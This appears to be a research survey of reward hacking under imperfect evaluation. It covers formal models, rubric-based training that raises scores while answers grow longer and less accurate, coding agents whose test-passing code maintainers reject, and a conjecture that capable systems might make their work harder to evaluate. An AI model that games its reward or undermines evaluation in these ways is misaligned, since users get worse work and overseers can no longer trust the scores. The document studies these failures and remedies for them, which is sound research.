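| 1 | 0 (ideal) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0 (ideal) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 2.68 |

At λ = 0.5, the unmeasured quality is more than a third below the ideal, but the total is only 5% below, because the measured quality makes up for most of the loss. At λ = 0.9, the total is 23% below the ideal.

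### Under-investment and decline

The last row of the table shows a limit of Proposition 1. With total effort of 4 and λ at 0.5, the unmeasured quality is 0.89, well below the ideal of 1.41 for that much effort, so the proposition holds. But it is above 0.71, its level under an ideal division of the original effort. Someone who compared the system before and after would see both qualities improve.

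The proposition therefore proves *under-investment*, meaning that a quality the evaluation doesn't cover gets less than its best share of the available effort. It doesn't prove *decline*, where the quality gets worse than it was, because it assumes nothing about how the system behaved before training. If an earlier version neglected the unmeasured quality even more, training on the measured one could improve that quality while still giving it too little effort.

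Whether the unmeasured quality declines depends on how much total effort grows and how strongly the reward drives behaviour. To bring the unmeasured quality back to 0.71, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2.5 at λ = 0.5 and about 50 at λ = 0.9. Total value recovers after effort increases by only about two-thirds, because the measured quality improves so much. So a system can be better overall while an unmeasured quality stays far below its old level.

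Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium" rather than a correctable bug. Proposition 1 supports this in the sense that an incomplete reward always leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't show that each new model will be worse than the last on whatever its evaluation omits.

Wang and Huang also propose using the distortion index to predict, before deployment, which qualities a system will neglect. Developers could estimate the reward weights from the reward model and the true weights from experts or user studies. They say that a covered quality with an index below 1 gets less effort than it should, but this is wrong as stated. If r₁ is 0.9 in the example and λ is 0.5, the first quality's index is 0.95, yet its effort rises from 0.5 to 0.78 because the second quality's index is only 0.5. Whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with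 the others. Assessors can also calculate the index only for qualities that someone has thought to list, which excludes many of the omissions that cause trouble.

### Whether effort is fixed and qualities compete

The assumption that total effort is fixed is the least realistic one for many AI systems. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a linear contract that gives an AI agent a share of the value of the output. The agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens, or pieces of text, to use on a task, so its total effort can respond to the reward. However, the analysis includes only one quality and assumes that the person paying can observe it, so it can't show how the agent would divide extra effort among several qualities.

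If an answer may contain only 100 words, words spent on a required disclaimer aren't available for the explanation. This kind of limit doesn't explain DeepSeek's five-number reply well, since the reply could have given a full explanation and still contained exactly five numbers. The two goals more likely competed because each extra sentence could introduce a sixth number. This conflict can exist even when effort is unlimited.

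Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one quality does nothing for the others. They acknowledge that careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so work on a quality the evaluation covers may also improve one it doesn't. In their view, this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, unless every uncovered quality is perfectly correlated with a covered one.

An incomplete reward doesn't always cause a loss. Suppose that in the worked example, half of any effort on the first quality also counts towards the second. The best plan is then to put all effort into the first, which gives qualities of 1 and 0.71. A system that responds only to the reward does the same, so nothing is lost, even though separate effort could still improve the second quality. If only a quarter of the effort carries over, the ideal qualities are 0.87 and 0.65, while a system with λ at 0.9 produces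 1 and 0.5. Total value falls from 1.53 to 1.50, a much smaller loss than with no carry-over.

Many real qualities probably overlap in this way, which may be why Pyatkin and colleagues' training barely affected mathematics and general knowledge but lowered the scores for whole answers. The models don't predict which pairs of qualities will help each other, so someone has to measure both.

### Tools and the cost of checking

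Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse when AI systems use tools, such as a search engine or a program that sends email. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the system uses it correctly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the system passes the right search result to the email program. They assume that a system with T tools has at least T + aT(T − 1)/2 qualities to check, where a is the share of pairs that interact meaningfully. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T, the share of qualities that evaluators can cover shrinks towards zero.

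If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that could check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of the total with 10 tools but only 10% with 100.

This depends on *a* staying constant as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend the assumption by saying that combining tools would be pointless if none of them interacted. But that shows only that some pairs interact. If each tool interacts with four others, 100 tools produce 300 qualities, and the same team could check them all. Even if the evaluation covers a shrinking share of qualities, the loss may not grow, because the uncovered interactions may matter very little. Wang and Huang suggest giving one model tool sets of different sizes and comparing the results on qualities that the evaluation omits.

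An evaluator could also score the final result as a whole, without listing the interactions. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is, and leaves every other direction uncontrolled. This objection fails in their own model, because the user's total value W is a single number and a system rewarded with W would divide its effort ideally. When a single score causes distortion, the cause is that it weights the qualities wrongly rather than that it is a single number, and evaluators may well get the weights wrong when they judge whole pieces of work.

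### What greater capability changes

More capable systems may do better on both measured and unmeasured qualities, which is the strongest reason to doubt that optimising a partial score usually makes the rest worse. Someone who learns to write better may satisfy more of a checklist and also produce a better essay. In the worked example, doubling the quality that each amount of effort produces would raise the unmeasured quality from 0.45 to 0.89 at λ = 0.5, the same effect as quadrupling total effort.

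The reply works only if the system continues to respond to the unmeasured quality. If λ is 1, the unmeasured quality gets no effort and stays at zero however capable the system becomes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem describes. Training might also increase capability and λ together. If total effort rises from 1 to 4 while λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the unmeasured quality falls from 0.45 to 0.20. In practice, the outcome depends on whether a system's general ability grows faster than its older habits fade, which none of the three models can predict.

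In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a system pursuing a fixed proxy based only on outcomes will produce a catastrophe if it is capable enough. With a suitable limit on capability, the same kind of proxy produces valuable results. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone do serious damage, but a highly capable one could find extreme, unanticipated ways to increase its reward.

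Catastrophe here is a technical term for performance below a threshold between the harmless results of a system that knows nothing and the results of a system that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal. The proof assumes that the system finds the policy that maximises its proxy and that the proxy contains too little information about what people want. Current training may be far from those conditions, but the result still means that improvement on unmeasured qualities at one level of capability doesn't guarantee improvement at the next.

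Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, a system might gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it. Measuring more qualities would then help less, because the system could undermine the evaluation faster than people could extend it.

### The right qualities with the wrong weights

An evaluation that covers everything that matters can still reward the wrong behavior if it weights the qualities badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but may trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. In its example, an AI system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. A proxy can increase with both and still reach its maximum where the restaurant serves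 as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

Their theorem concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Let η be some low level of true value. If the possible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind that drives true value down to η or below exists if and only if some state on the frontier has true value that low. Covering every attribute therefore gives some protection, because the system will end up on the frontier and won't waste resources. The worst outcome is possible only if the possible states have an unusual shape. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce one.

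How much value a given error in the weights loses also depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. If a and b can add up to at most 10, maximizing the proxy gives a = 0 and b = 10, for a true value of 10 out of a possible 20. If instead their squares can add up to at most 100, maximizing the proxy gives about 4.5 for a and 8.9 for b, for a true value of 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. The same error loses half the possible value in the first case and a fifth in the second, because in the second case each further gain in b requires a larger sacrifice of a.

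Some of the expert rubrics that Aich and colleagues examined had weighting errors. In Wang and Huang's model, such errors work the same way as omissions. Suppose that the reward in the square-root example fully determines behaviour and covers both qualities, but gives the second only half its proper weight. The effective weights are again 1 and 0.5, so the system produces 0.89 of the first quality and 0.45 of the second, just as it did when the reward omitted the second quality and λ was 0.5. The total value is 5% lower than it would be with the proper weights, and it would be 23% lower if the second quality got only a tenth of its proper weight.

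## Language models trained on checklists of criteria

A developer who trains a model on a rubric has to turn the grader's verdicts on separate criteria into one number. The usual method adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the grader decides the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. If a criterion describes a fault, the answer gets the credit for avoiding it.

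Suppose a rubric for a medical question has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine are presence-based, and an answer meets each one by stating a particular fact. The tenth is absence-based, and an answer meets it by containing no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and nothing false scores 5 out of 10. A longer answer with six of the facts and some false statements fails the tenth criterion but scores 6, so training would make it more likely. The short answer would score higher only if the tenth criterion were worth more than two facts. The longer answer also gets the same score whether it contains one false statement or twenty.

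### The case for rubrics

When no program can check a model's answers, developers often train it with a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Language models wrote the rubrics, which had 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts.

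In the most successful version, a language-model judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on the same judge's scores without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the larger gain partly reflects agreement between two similar measures, but that can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions.

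The models that wrote the rubrics had also seen a reference answer to each prompt. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training with neither a rubric nor a reference answer gave a score of 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% with a reference answer alone, 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric based on one. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each.

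Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 requests from real users. A larger language model scored pairs of answers on each item, and small programs helped where an exact check was possible. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score. The model improved on all five benchmarks they tried, including by 3 points on Arena-Hard. Training with reward models instead gave mixed results, though one did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, which, like Arena-Hard, compares whole answers.

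Optimising a checklist clearly didn't lower the quality of whole answers in this case, but in an early version, models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added an item with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring a direct response without excessive or off-topic information. The reported gains therefore come from checklists with a heavily weighted criterion that mostly checks for the absence of faults. The model also learned from pairs of answers that the researchers had collected before training began. This probably gave it less chance to find exploits than reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new answers throughout training.

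### Grader errors under training

A rubric score can rise without a matching improvement in the answers. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, May 2026) distinguishes these two causes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each domain, one run used a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) evaluated the results but took no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority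 on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both domains.

To measure grader errors, the researchers kept the answers and rubrics the same and changed only the grader. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise when trained with the weak grader on medical prompts.

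Training makes an answer more likely whenever the grader gives it credit, even by mistake, so the model's answers gradually concentrate where the grader errs. As a result, a grader that was right about most criteria before training was wrong about most of the new credits it gave by the end. Many of its mistakes were simple, such as accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the precise claim. These are errors in judging specific criteria, which is the easier kind of judgement according to the first premise.

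The panel's members matched the verdicts of human experts only about as well as the strong grader did, so some of the disagreements in the strong-grader runs may be the panel's mistakes. HealthBench provides a partly independent check. The weak-grader medical run's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7%, which was still better than the original model's score. The strong-grader run ended at 31.6%.

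### What the rubric left out

In a second comparison, the same judges compared answers from the strong-grader medical run with answers from the untrained model on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
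|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics partly explain this pattern. A language model sorted their 12,956 criteria by type and found that presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add these disclaimers to almost any answer. Even so, the judges' rating for safety fell slightly.

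Answers also became almost three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but about the same share of their claims was incorrect (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect the judges' instructions, which tied that rating to the number of false claims and gave the lowest score to answers with five or more. Judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. A longer answer with the same error rate would therefore get a lower rating. The judges also rated five named qualities before giving an overall score, so they still had criteria when the rubric was removed. Patients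 may well share these preferences, because each additional false claim can do harm, but judges with other instructions might have reported a smaller decline.

The decline was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the same trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. However, the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges didn't see them when rating the answers, so the smaller decline must have another cause, perhaps the type of question.

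Overall quality fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one, even though the rubrics stayed the same. When GPT-5.4 alone rated all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one.

Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models were small, and the tests on larger ones covered only the weak grader's errors. The reference judges were language models, which may share biases. The evidence that presence-based weight caused the decline is only correlational, because the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

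### Faults that nobody listed

This experiment fits poorly with the claim that defects are the easy part of evaluation. Nearly all the rubric's weight was on things a good answer should contain. Where the answers got worse, it was mostly because they had more defects, including false claims, padding and digressions. The judges took these defects into account when they assessed whole answers without the rubric.

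Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead, so most errors are left unspecified.

Rubric writers can avoid listing every error by using a general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements". But the grader then has no particular fact to look for and has to know which statements are true. Such criteria accounted for only 3.6% of the weight in the medical rubrics. The writers could have given them more, so the lack of attention to errors was partly avoidable.

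### Adding criteria up or grouping them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal with other models and three training runs per setting, but attributes it more to how the reward combines criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and scored their medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate physician-written criteria, never used in training, about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. For the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose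 text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The reversal depended on the domain. Two language models compared answers without a rubric. The table shows how often they preferred the untrained model's answer when they gave a clear verdict.

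| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Training on rubrics improved writing, according to both judges. In science, whether it helped or harmed depends almost entirely on the judge, so any result based on a single language-model judge calls for caution.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. In medicine, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets all its criteria. Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care.

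When grouped criteria count only if all of them are met, completing a nearly finished group raises the reward more than meeting an isolated criterion. Suppose a group contains five criteria of weight 1, and the model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first four. Meeting the fifth then adds 5 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.3, to the expected total, compared with 1 if the reward were the sum of the criteria met. If the chance for each of the first four is 95%, meeting the fifth adds about 4.1.

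The researchers compared this with several other changes, using the smaller model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Added up, with critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
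| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria made almost no difference, but every change to how the criteria combine helped. A single overall score from a judge given the list worked as well as grouping, consistent with what Gunjal and colleagues found. This suggests that a rubric may help mainly as a list of what to look for, and that separate verdicts may be unnecessary. In science, however, only the rewritten groups helped much.

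ProRubric recovers 38% of the lost appropriateness. Most of the loss remains, so the method of combining criteria can't be the whole explanation. About 2 of the nearly 11 points recovered also came from the failure clauses, which add faults that the original criteria omitted. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so training still rewards extra material, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in two-thirds of decided cases, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

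Imitation did better on appropriateness than any of these rewards. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained the model to copy whichever of six answers had the highest rubric score. Those answers may already have been better than the model's own, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond. But the result suggests that rubrics can be safe for choosing examples even where optimising a rubric score does harm.

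### Stopping early

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for the peak by grading answers every 20 steps with the training grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger grader (Claude Sonnet 4.6). On difficult HealthBench questions, the stronger grader's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

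The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, which is why developers don't use it throughout. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

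The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model's ordinary answers become more like the ones it writes when given the rubric. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score always peaked at or near the end of the run.

This signal can show when grader errors have taken over, but not when the rubric is incomplete, because it measures progress towards the rubric. In the strong-grader medical run, the signal peaked near the end of training, at the model the judges rated 1.02 points worse overall. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, so a developer would have had to stop training almost immediately to avoid this drop.

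### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to slow the decline by removing a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. They scored all answers to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. This was meant to stop a stock phrase or template that satisfies one criterion from earning credit every time.

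Removing half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Removing 60% lowered the medical score below its level without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what mattered. Peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the later average with dropout, so a developer who could recognise the peak would gain more by stopping there than by using dropout.

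Some rubrics state the same requirement several times. If ordinary dropout removes each criterion independently with 50% probability, three near-copies all disappear only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* removes similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across three model sizes and two domains.

The researchers repeated only one setting, and its results varied as much as the reported effects. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, ordinary dropout averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, against 23.2% without dropout. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in the later pair of runs but trailed it by 1.1 points in the earlier pair. The larger effect in science is more convincing, but it too comes from single runs. Training with dropout also can't reward a quality that no criterion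 mentions.

### Balancing the dimensions

A quality can decline during training even when the rubric includes it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that when a model was trained on chat rubrics, its score on the conciseness criteria fell steadily as its total score rose. Those criteria carried little weight, and the model could gain more points by adding content.

Their method gives each dimension equal weight. The model writes eight answers to a prompt. For each dimension, the method takes each answer's score, subtracts the average of the eight scores, and divides by their standard deviation. It then averages each answer's results across dimensions. Suppose a rubric has eight content criteria and two style criteria, and the model has written only two answers. The first meets seven content criteria and no style criteria, and the second meets five and one. Simple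 addition puts the first answer ahead by 7 to 6. Under their method the answers tie, because each leads on one dimension and the two leads count equally.

The table gives benchmark scores for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600 for the trained versions.

| Reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
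| Ordinary rubric score | 67.4 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The ordinary rubric score improved chat answers here even in comparisons of whole answers, though neglecting conciseness made the gain smaller. Balancing the weights helped most in chat and science, where they were most uneven. Answers still grew longer, but more slowly, averaging 4,496 characters by step 600 compared with 5,180 under the ordinary score. Equal weights may also be wrong for some questions, since someone asking about a drug dose probably cares more about accuracy than style.

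Balancing can't restore a quality that the rubric omits. For chat, Xia and colleagues added a reward model's score for the whole answer, after removing the part that the rubric's dimensions could predict. This raised the Arena-Hard average to 79.6, but the reward model alone reached 77.1, almost ten points more than the ordinary rubric score. On this test, a holistic judgement was a much better training signal than a list of criteria, and adding the list gained only 2.5 points. Arena-Hard compares whole answers, which may favour a reward of the same kind, and the researchers had no suitable reward model for medicine or science.

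### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the revision adds a check.

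The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out a faulty answer, perhaps because some of the repairs penalised good answers. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark), so the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

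Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other generated rubrics, though never by more than two points. The lead remained when the benchmarks corrected for length or style, which suggests it didn't come just from longer answers. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because Yang, Zhang and colleagues didn't track whether a stronger judge's scores began to fall during training. The repairs also cover only faults the attacking model finds and the judge detects. A model in training makes many more attempts against the same rubric and may find others.

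## Program code that passes its tests but is not accepted

A computer can check some of a program's behavior by running it, without a rubric or a language-model judge. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. For a function that slices text, a test might call it to get the first three letters of "hello" and fail unless it returns "hel". Developers rerun a project's tests after each change to check whether it broke anything.

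Passing the tests isn't enough to get a change into a shared project. On sites such as GitHub, a contributor proposes edits in a *pull request*. One of the project's *maintainers* reads them and either *merges* them into the project or asks for changes. Maintainers care whether the code works and whether other people will be able to read, extend and repair it.

The benchmark SWE-bench grades code by running tests, without a maintainer's review. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, describes it as one that AI companies love to cite when they release a model. It has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a project's code from before a past change, along with the bug report or request that led to the change. The model's solution must pass the tests that failed before the human developer's change and passed after it, without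 breaking any tests that passed before. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems, which people screened for unfair tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a later benchmark with longer tasks.

Test suites became the standard grader largely because the projects' developers had already written them, and they run quickly on any new model's code without a reviewer. The same properties make tests a convenient reward for reinforcement learning.

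### Eighteen tasks from two projects

*Research Update* (August 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a reviewer's verdict on the same work. The 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects and had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Without seeing the tests, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed them 38% of the time on average. METR staff then read one submission for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

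One task was to write a function that slices text by *grapheme clusters*, the units that readers see as single characters. A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several joined together, and JavaScript's built-in slicing can cut it apart. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, including one that picks the family out of a row of three emoji, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version. But it was longer than the human version, counted clusters with new code instead of the library's existing function, and added unnecessary checks on input types. The submission also had inadequate tests and documentation and broke the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix all this.

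The overall result of "none of 15" is weaker than it looks, because only four of those submissions had passed the tests. By the calculation behind the rule of three, four rejections out of four are compatible with as many as about half of all passing submissions being ready.

Those four all lacked adequate tests, three had documentation problems, and three had problems with formatting or type declarations. One also had a fault in its core functionality that the tests hadn't caught. Programs can detect many errors in formatting and type declarations automatically, so some of the faults the tests missed were as easy to measure as anything the tests covered.

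METR's staff were not maintainers of these projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. The four passing submissions needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a person took to do a typical task from scratch. METR suggests that better instructions, with examples from the project, might have closed part of the gap.

### What maintainers would merge

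In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents had no proper instructions to write any.

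The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points before it.

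Together, the two differences imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR counted every change that failed the tests as rejected. That seems fair, because maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted difference between about 16 and 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, since they were already part of the projects. That would make the 68% too high and the adjusted difference too large. But the difference is too large for these problems to account for all of it.

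Many rejections were for code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Tests ignore such problems of style and readability. But maintainers rejected other changes because they didn't solve the reported problem or because they broke something else, so the tests also missed specific functional defects. Some of these verdicts may be mistaken, because the maintainers had to judge the old code without their usual automatic checks.

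The automatic scores also improved 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates. This is weak evidence that quality is falling behind, since the standard error is 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn acceptance improved faster than the automatic scores.

Even a clear difference in pace wouldn't show that quality declined. METR also estimated the length of the tasks each model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Judged by the tests, the estimate rose from 4 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, to 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judged by the maintainers' decisions, it rose from 2 minutes to 8, so the tests exaggerated the progress, but the models did improve. Neither METR study compared a model before and after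 training on tests, so they can't show what such training does to code quality. They also include no models from after 2025, and the models they tested made a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review.

### Faults in the tests

Tests can reject good code as well as accept bad code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

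Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, and so failed correct solutions. Some descriptions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, and others pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The remaining problem was tests that covered too little and passed incomplete work. Engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

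The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and so could training data that included the published solutions, a problem OpenAI had already found in SWE-bench Verified. After the audit, OpenAI retracted its earlier recommendation to replace SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro.

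Many of these faults resemble a wrong answer key. Better tests would fix them and catch more of the malfunctions that METR's maintainers noticed, but they wouldn't measure whether the next developer can understand the code.

### Counting poor structure

Other programs might be able to measure code quality if someone can define what to count. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 21 small C++ programming tasks, each with ordinary tests and a hidden check on one aspect of the code's structure. In one task, a model had to extend a function that adds two numbers to work for four types of number. Of the 23 model set-ups, 17 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. The copies pass every ordinary test but fail the structural check, which requires one general definition so that each new type doesn't need another copy.

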